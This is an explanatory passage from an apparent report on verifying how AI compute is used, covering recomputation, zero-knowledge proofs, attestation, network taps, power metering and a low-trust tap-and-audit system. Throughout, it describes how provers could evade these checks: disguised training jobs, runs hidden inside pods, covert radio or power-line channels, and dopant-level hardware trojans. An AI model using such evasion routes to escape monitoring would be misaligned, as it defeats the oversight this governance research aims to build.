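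The check also takes less time than generating the text did. The verifier already has all the tokens, so it can process them at once instead of producing them one by one, which is often three to five times as fast.

Training is harder to repeat because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small rounding differences carry forward and can grow. Thousands of GPUs also pool their results at every step, so the order of addition has many more chances to change. Proof-of-learning limits the problem by dividing the run into short sections. The developer regularly saves the weights, along with a record of the data used since the last save. The verifier starts from one saved set of weights, repeats the training up to the next save, and checks that the resulting weights are close to the developer's. It has to allow some difference for rounding, and a cheat may be able to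 exploit that allowance. Karvonen and colleagues tested only inference, so their 98% result is little evidence of how well this would work.

The amount of computing needed to repeat the work depends on the size of the sample. The rented GPUs in the example provide 11.5 million GPU-hours, and repeating 1% of that would take 480 GPUs about ten days. If the work is secret, both sides also have to trust the place where the verifier repeats it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order" between states. Harack and colleagues include a jointly verified data centre in one of their schemes. They judged in 2025 that states couldn't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort.

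In the example, the verifier would ask for the climate program and its data. A careless customer would have nothing to show, but a better-prepared one might have run a real simulation on a few of the GPUs, and a rerun of a sample would match perfectly. The verifier would discover the deception only by noticing that the simulation accounted for, say, 500,000 of the 11.5 million GPU-hours on the bill. The customer could account for the rest by making the simulation needlessly slow, which is another form of the disguise problem that Baker and colleagues list as unsolved.

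Recomputation shows that the declared program gives the declared result, but not which chips ran the program or what else they did. Attestation can tie a job to a particular chip without anyone rerunning the job, but only if the chip is trustworthy.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a short mathematical proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly, and it reveals nothing about the secret inputs. A company could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without showing anyone the weights. The verifier needs to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it, not the company, the cloud provider or any chip vendor.

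The difficulty is that proofs are slow to generate. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to prove each token from a 7-billion-parameter model. If the model normally produces 50 tokens a second, proving a token takes about 130,000 times as long as generating it. Another system, zkLLM (2024), took 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

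Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that zkLLM would need 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer. This may be much too high, because it counts a separate pass for every token, while a single pass can process a finished text. If one pass covered all 2,000 tokens, a GPU performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 0.13 seconds for the ordinary calculation, and the proof would still take about 6,000 times as long. Newer proof systems may be faster, but frontier models are far larger than these two.

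If proving a training run takes 6,000 times the original work, proving a 60-day run would take the same GPUs almost 1,000 years. This comparison is rough, since proofs of training differ from proofs of inference, but ordinary speed improvements would not close the gap.

For inference, the prover can save work by proving only a random sample of answers. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives an example in which a company cheats on 10% of requests and each check of a dishonest answer has just a 1% chance of exposing it. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance of catching the company is

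log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − 0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

As with sampling chips, the number of checks the verifier needs depends on the rate of cheating and hardly at all on the total number of requests, even if the company handles billions a day. If the company cheated on only one request in 10,000, the verifier would need about 3 million checks.

Even an instant proof wouldn't show that a customer who declared a climate simulation was using all the GPUs for it. The customer could run a small simulation, prove that it was correct, and use the rest of the GPUs for training. Like recomputation, the proof covers only the calculation that the customer declared.

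### When is software enough?

The best argument for software is that a regulator can use it now to monitor existing data centres, without waiting for better chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier worked on chips from four generations, including the A100, which is older than the H100. On a GPU model that was not in its training data, it correctly classified more than 99% of the undisguised jobs.

Software is also much easier to correct. When someone finds a new way to disguise training, the regulator can send out a retrained classifier, perhaps within days. If a chip's root secret leaks, the only remedy may be to replace the chip. And a verifier that relies on a cloud company's own records doesn't have to worry that the chip vendor has kept copies of the keys.

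Software-based monitoring is also less intrusive. Basic readings and bills show how much computing a customer did and roughly what kind, but not the customer's code, data or model. Software is therefore a reasonable way to routinely monitor many customers, with closer inspection only for those who look suspicious.

Software-based monitoring works well if the cloud company is independent of its customer and subject to the regulator's laws. The company then controls the hardware and can face penalties for false records, so there is little need for hardware attestation. For export controls on rented chips, identity checks may be more useful than attestation because they can reveal who is paying.

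The arrangement is weaker if the cloud company has an interest in hiding the job, for example because the customer may be worth billions of dollars to it. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, so it is both the cloud company and the customer. A regulator would then need auditors or some evidence that the firm can't edit. Rival governments wouldn't accept each other's cloud companies as independent. Between them, software monitoring could catch mistakes and careless cheating, but a government could defeat most of it by ordering its companies to falsify their records.

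### The methods compared

The readiness labels in quotation marks are Ansari's.

| Method | What it reveals | Whom the verifier has to trust | Readiness | What it takes to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | The most computing a customer could have done | The cloud company | "Currently deployable" | Splitting the job between companies, or the cloud company's help |
| Identity checks | Who is renting the chips | The cloud company and the documents it checks | "Near-term" | A convincing front company or a borrowed name |
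| Job classification | Whether a job looks like training | Whoever takes the readings | "Currently deployable" with cooperative clouds, "near-term" against evasion | For a customer, a new disguise and slower training; for an owner, false readings |
| Logging programs | Potentially the programs, files and data used | Whoever controls the operating system | Available now | Control of the operating system |
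| Recomputation | Whether declared work gives the declared result | The machines that repeat the work | Tested for inference; training between states needs a trusted cluster | Declaring a different, genuine job, or code and data built to fool the check |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether a declared calculation is correct | The mathematics and the proof software | Far too slow for frontier models, except perhaps on small samples of inference | Leaving the forbidden job undeclared |
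| Attestation | Which software a particular chip loaded | The chip and its vendor | "Near-term" for inference, "requires R&D" for training | A stolen key, subverted firmware, a dishonest vendor, or a disguised program |

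## Can a verifier avoid trusting the inspected party's chips?

With attestation, the same chip does the work and produces the evidence about it, so a prover that takes control of the chip controls both. Some researchers would prefer to collect the evidence with separate equipment, so that the verifier doesn't have to trust the AI chip's reports.

Baker and colleagues think that using separate monitoring devices would also make good security easier to achieve. Tightening an AI chip's security can mean delaying the chip, replacing it or changing suppliers, and chip companies have a commercial incentive to prioritize speed and early release. Their security record so far is mixed, with Intel counting 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. A monitoring device can be slow and simple, and its designers can concentrate on security.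 But most such devices also contain chips, which both sides need a reason to trust.

### A separate processor in a protected enclosure

*Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, sets out the technical options for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Each AI chip would get a "guarantee processor" that monitors the chip's work and checks it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect the hardware from tampering. The design would be open source so that both sides could search it for back doors, and changing the rules would require approval from parties named in advance.

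The enclosure's required strength depends on what the prover is promising. If the verifier only wants to check past work, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, because nobody could open a large number of them unnoticed. A promise about future work is harder to secure, since a government could abandon the agreement and openly break into the enclosures. The enclosure would then have to disable the AI chip permanently before anyone could bypass the rules or extract the keys, so a false alarm could destroy a working chip.

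In the most secure design, called an interlock, the guarantee processor has direct access to the path that carries data into and out of the AI chip, so it doesn't rely on the chip to report its own activity. One way to build this is to modify the network interface controller, the component that connects the chip to the network, which another company might be able to do without the chipmaker's help. A simpler device could plug into a spare slot in the server and read the AI chip's memory, but the data would pass through several components that a skilled prover could use to falsify it. As of April 2025, confidential computing also blocked outside devices from reading the memory directly, so a verifier might have had to choose between this method and attestation.

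Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, but funding was small for a device that might have to go on millions of chips. According to Baker and colleagues, FlexHEG research received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and funders expected to spend another $2 million to $10 million on hardware-enabled mechanisms of all kinds.

### Recording the traffic between machines

A network tap copies the data that passes along a connection. Chips working on a large job constantly exchange data, so a job the prover hasn't declared should leave traces in the traffic.

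Baker and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to put the taps. A tap on the connections between an AI chip and its memory, or between neighbouring chips, would capture the most, but these connections carry terabytes a second. Nvidia's NVLink is also proprietary, and manufacturers package the memory together with the chip, so adding a tap would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the server. Connections between servers carry about 100 gigabytes a second and use more standardised parts that are easier to replace, but a tap there would miss everything that the GPUs inside one server send to each other.

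Even the slower connections produce too much data to keep. At 100 gigabytes a second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. At full speed, the 1,250 servers in a 10,000-GPU data centre would produce 125 terabytes a second, or almost 11 million terabytes a day. Even one part in 10,000 of that would be more than 1,000 terabytes a day. The taps would therefore have to store small random samples, process the data as it passed, or both.

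The samples would include GPU kernels, the small programs that tell a GPU what to calculate. The verifier would rerun some of them on trusted machines to confirm that they do what the prover claims. It would then have to establish that the traffic came only from the declared job. It could predict the traffic from the declared code, or try to reconstruct the code from the traffic, but Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem.

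Encryption is also an obstacle, because a tap on an encrypted connection records only scrambled data, and confidential computing encrypts more connections with each generation of hardware. The prover could release the keys to analysis chips that it supervises, if the hardware allows that. Otherwise, the prover would have to leave confidential computing off during normal work and turn it on only for occasional tests.

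### Measuring power

Physical sensors avoid the encryption problem because a chip uses electricity whether or not its data is readable. They also don't depend on software that the owner controls. In principle, the calculation is simple:

operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

The second quantity is difficult to estimate because it depends on the kind of calculation, how much data the chip moves, its clock speed and its temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. In Gloria Z's example, a forbidden run could be hidden in 1% of a data centre's computing, which is no larger than that variation.

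One power reading can also fit different jobs. Suppose the reading from one server fits either 100 units of job A or 200 units of job B, and the reading from another fits either 200 units of A or 100 units of B. The prover runs 200 units of B on the first server and 200 units of A on the second, but declares 100 units of A on the first and 100 units of B on the second. Both declarations fit the readings, and half the work stays hidden. Baker and colleagues would reject combinations of declarations that use the hardware so inefficiently.

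The verifier could instead compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. This might catch an undeclared job that a check of total power use would miss, unless the prover could finish the declared job in fewer chip-hours while keeping that job's usual power pattern.

More precise measurements need more equipment. A few ordinary meters could cover a whole data centre, but their readings would include the power used by cooling, CPUs and network equipment. Measuring each AI chip separately might require changes to the server. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. Baker and colleagues conclude that monitoring from outside the chip suits agreements that can tolerate a fairly large margin of error. A treaty limit of 10²⁴ operations would leave little room for such error.

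### From the tap to the verifier

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) combines many of these ideas into one system. It is a working draft, which MIRI published partly to attract corrections. The paper assumes that the prover and verifier are hostile governments, each working with all its country's companies, and that neither will ever trust the other's chips.

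The taps go on the connection between a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips, and everything outside it. This connection carries users' requests, the model's answers and files, which amount to far less data than the chips exchange within the pod. Here is what happens to one request:

1. The request enters the pod and the answer leaves. The verifier's tap calculates hashes of successive groups of data packets without interpreting their contents.
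2. The hashes leave the tap through an optical fibre. A splitter, which can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, gives the prover a copy of the signal. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice if the tap sent anything else.
3. The prover's equipment turns the light into an electrical signal and back into light, and can change its timing. This removes any message hidden in the light itself. Another splitter lets the verifier's device confirm that the hashes went out unaltered.
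4. The prover keeps the original data, or makes sure it can reproduce it, and lists what each group of hashes represents.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link. The prover has to supply the matching data to an isolated auditing area inside its own data centre.
6. The auditing area contains at least three small clusters. The prover, the verifier and a third party each provide one that they trust. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the calculation and tests the result against the rules.
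7. If the clusters agree, the verifier receives a short answer. When nothing is wrong, this may be only the hashes it asked about. When something is wrong, it may be the hashes of the suspicious data.

The verifier never receives the request, the answer or the model's weights. If the prover can't produce the data for a hash, it fails the check. The two sides investigate if the repeated calculation gives a different result or if the clusters disagree. When the clusters disagree, no result leaves the auditing area. A dishonest verifier could cause disagreements deliberately, and each one would leak one bit of information, so the two sides would agree in advance on how many to tolerate.

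Repeating a large model's computation takes fast AI chips, which the verifier may not be able to make or trust. Cankaya proposes having a simple, trusted computer send the inputs to a fast, untrusted chip without revealing the prover's claimed result. A compromised chip can't fake a match without access to that result.

The system relies on deterrence, since the verifier has to catch a prover only once to reveal that it is secretly cheating. As with altered chips, a few thousand random checks would usually expose cheating on even 0.1% of the records.

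### Objections to the system

The system doesn't address hidden data centres, and even in known ones, a pod is large enough to hide some training runs. Gloria Z's hidden training run needs the equivalent of only 100 GPUs, which would fit inside one pod, so the traffic between them would never reach a tap. Cankaya proposes comparing the pod's output with what its hardware should be able to produce. The verifier could also have the pod's memory filled with random data to erase anything hidden there. This would stop work for tens of minutes, or for hours if the solid-state drives were filled too.

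The prover might also smuggle data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya aims to use shielding, filters and jamming to keep such channels below kilobits a second, since blocking them completely is much harder. At 1,000 bits a second, exporting a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights would take about 35 years. But a token of text needs only about 17 bits, so the same channel could carry nearly 60 tokens a second from a hidden model. The limit would therefore protect much better against secretly exporting a model than against secretly running one inside the pod.

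False alarms may be the hardest problem politically. A hash can fail to match because the prover cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the auditing software has a bug, and the mismatch looks the same in each case. The agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but if it accepts malfunction as an excuse, cheats will use it. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, so even one failure per million honest checks would cause false alarms every day. The draft proposes testing the system beforehand to learn the usual causes, then agreeing on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that must end in a finding of error or cheating, but it doesn't specify those investigations.

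Another objection is that rounding differences can make an honest recomputation fail to match. Cankaya thinks the prover can solve this by avoiding calculations whose order depends on which part finishes first, and by recording the chip model, the exact weights, how the chips divide the work, the software versions, and the number of requests processed together. Only that number changes during inference. Software can then imitate the original chip's rounding on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small language model, with a program not yet optimised for speed.

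The reply is less convincing for training. The demonstration covered inference, and a frontier training run is far too big for one pod. The verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one pod or tap the much busier connections inside it, probably by randomly sampling the light in the fibres. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is still studying whether optical splitters work at those speeds. If a training run can't be repeated exactly, the verifier will have to accept approximate matches, which leave room for cheating. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments, random hardware variation was small compared with the signs of cheating, so approximate checks could still be useful.

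### The case for keeping attestation

Outside equipment has to infer what a chip is doing. An attesting chip has direct access to its own code and data, so Baker and colleagues think on-chip methods could eventually have the smallest margins of error. If the hardware is sound, the chip can also record jobs that a tap would miss because they send no data past it.

Gloria Z's argument is mainly economic. AI companies already use TEEs to sell private services, and they need much of what a verifier needs, such as attestation across several GPUs, software that outsiders can audit, and protection for trade secrets. Governments could build on this work instead of persuading companies to pay for monitoring equipment that earns them nothing. Network taps for AI verification have no comparable market.

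Commercial customers probably won't fund everything a treaty needs, because few would pay extra for a chip that could withstand a government with years of physical access. But they could still fund most of the software and much of the hardware.

The methods can also check one another. Gloria Z suggests comparing attested records with power readings and network traffic. A prover with a stolen attestation key could forge the chip's report, but it would also have to make the power readings and network traffic match it.

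### Open security designs

Attestation would require less trust in vendors if outsiders could examine the part of the chip that performs it, called the root of trust. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for this part. A Chinese engineer could use such a design to check how an American chip measures its first firmware and protects its keys, without needing the design of the whole GPU. Many independent experts can also look for flaws. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees described a hardware security laboratory that does 90% of its attack testing on open-source systems, because they are easier to study and their developers are more willing to make changes.

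Gloria Z notes that some commercial products, including Chromebooks, already contain open security chips. She thinks the biggest problem with using TEEs for AI governance is that hardware is hard to audit, and she sees open designs as substantial progress. But open designs leave manufacturing and the supply chain opaque. Publishing a design doesn't prove that the foundry manufactured it, that the rest of the chip can't bypass it, or that nobody kept a copy of the key.

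Taking sample chips apart could resolve some doubts about the inspected party's hardware, but perhaps not all. Cankaya cites researchers who created a hardware trojan by changing only the dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. The circuit layout stayed the same, and the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

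Cankaya therefore advises researchers to give low priority to developing AI chips or general-purpose processors that rivals can both trust. FlexHEG is more exposed to this problem than Cankaya's system because both governments would have to trust the same guarantee processor. In Cankaya's system, they have to agree only on components such as glass splitters, one-way links and enclosures, which are much easier to inspect. Cankaya's system is therefore more plausible for verification between the United States and China, while open roots of trust may be good enough for a domestic regulator.

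### Retrofitting or replacing

If the chips already in data centres turn out to be insecure, someone has to replace them or monitor them from outside. As an illustration, Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They chose 4 million because Nvidia shipped nearly that many data-centre GPUs of all kinds in 2023 alone, so the total today would be higher.

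Cankaya wants monitoring equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For the same 4 million chips, those limits would be $12 billion and $1.2 billion. These are targets, since nobody has built the complete system. At 400 chips per pod, the system would have to cover 10,000 pods. Baker and colleagues warn that the most precise monitoring could need a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices.

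Retrofitting should also be faster. Cankaya hopes for deployment within weeks or months, using parts that manufacturers already sell. Companies already tap networks on a smaller scale. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 network taps in Frankfurt. But deployment could begin only after more development and testing, because one important component doesn't exist yet, a hard-wired device that removes hidden messages from network traffic.

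Hardware built into the chip would be harder to disconnect or deceive than equipment added later, but switching to new chips would take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chipmakers began in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034.

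Waiting for the normal replacement cycle would avoid most of the $120 billion, because data centres buy new chips every few years anyway. The only extra cost would then be the security features, which might also slow the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with the methods that are closest to ready and improving the chips over a longer period. Until then, any agreement would have to cover millions of chips that were not designed to resist tampering by their owners.
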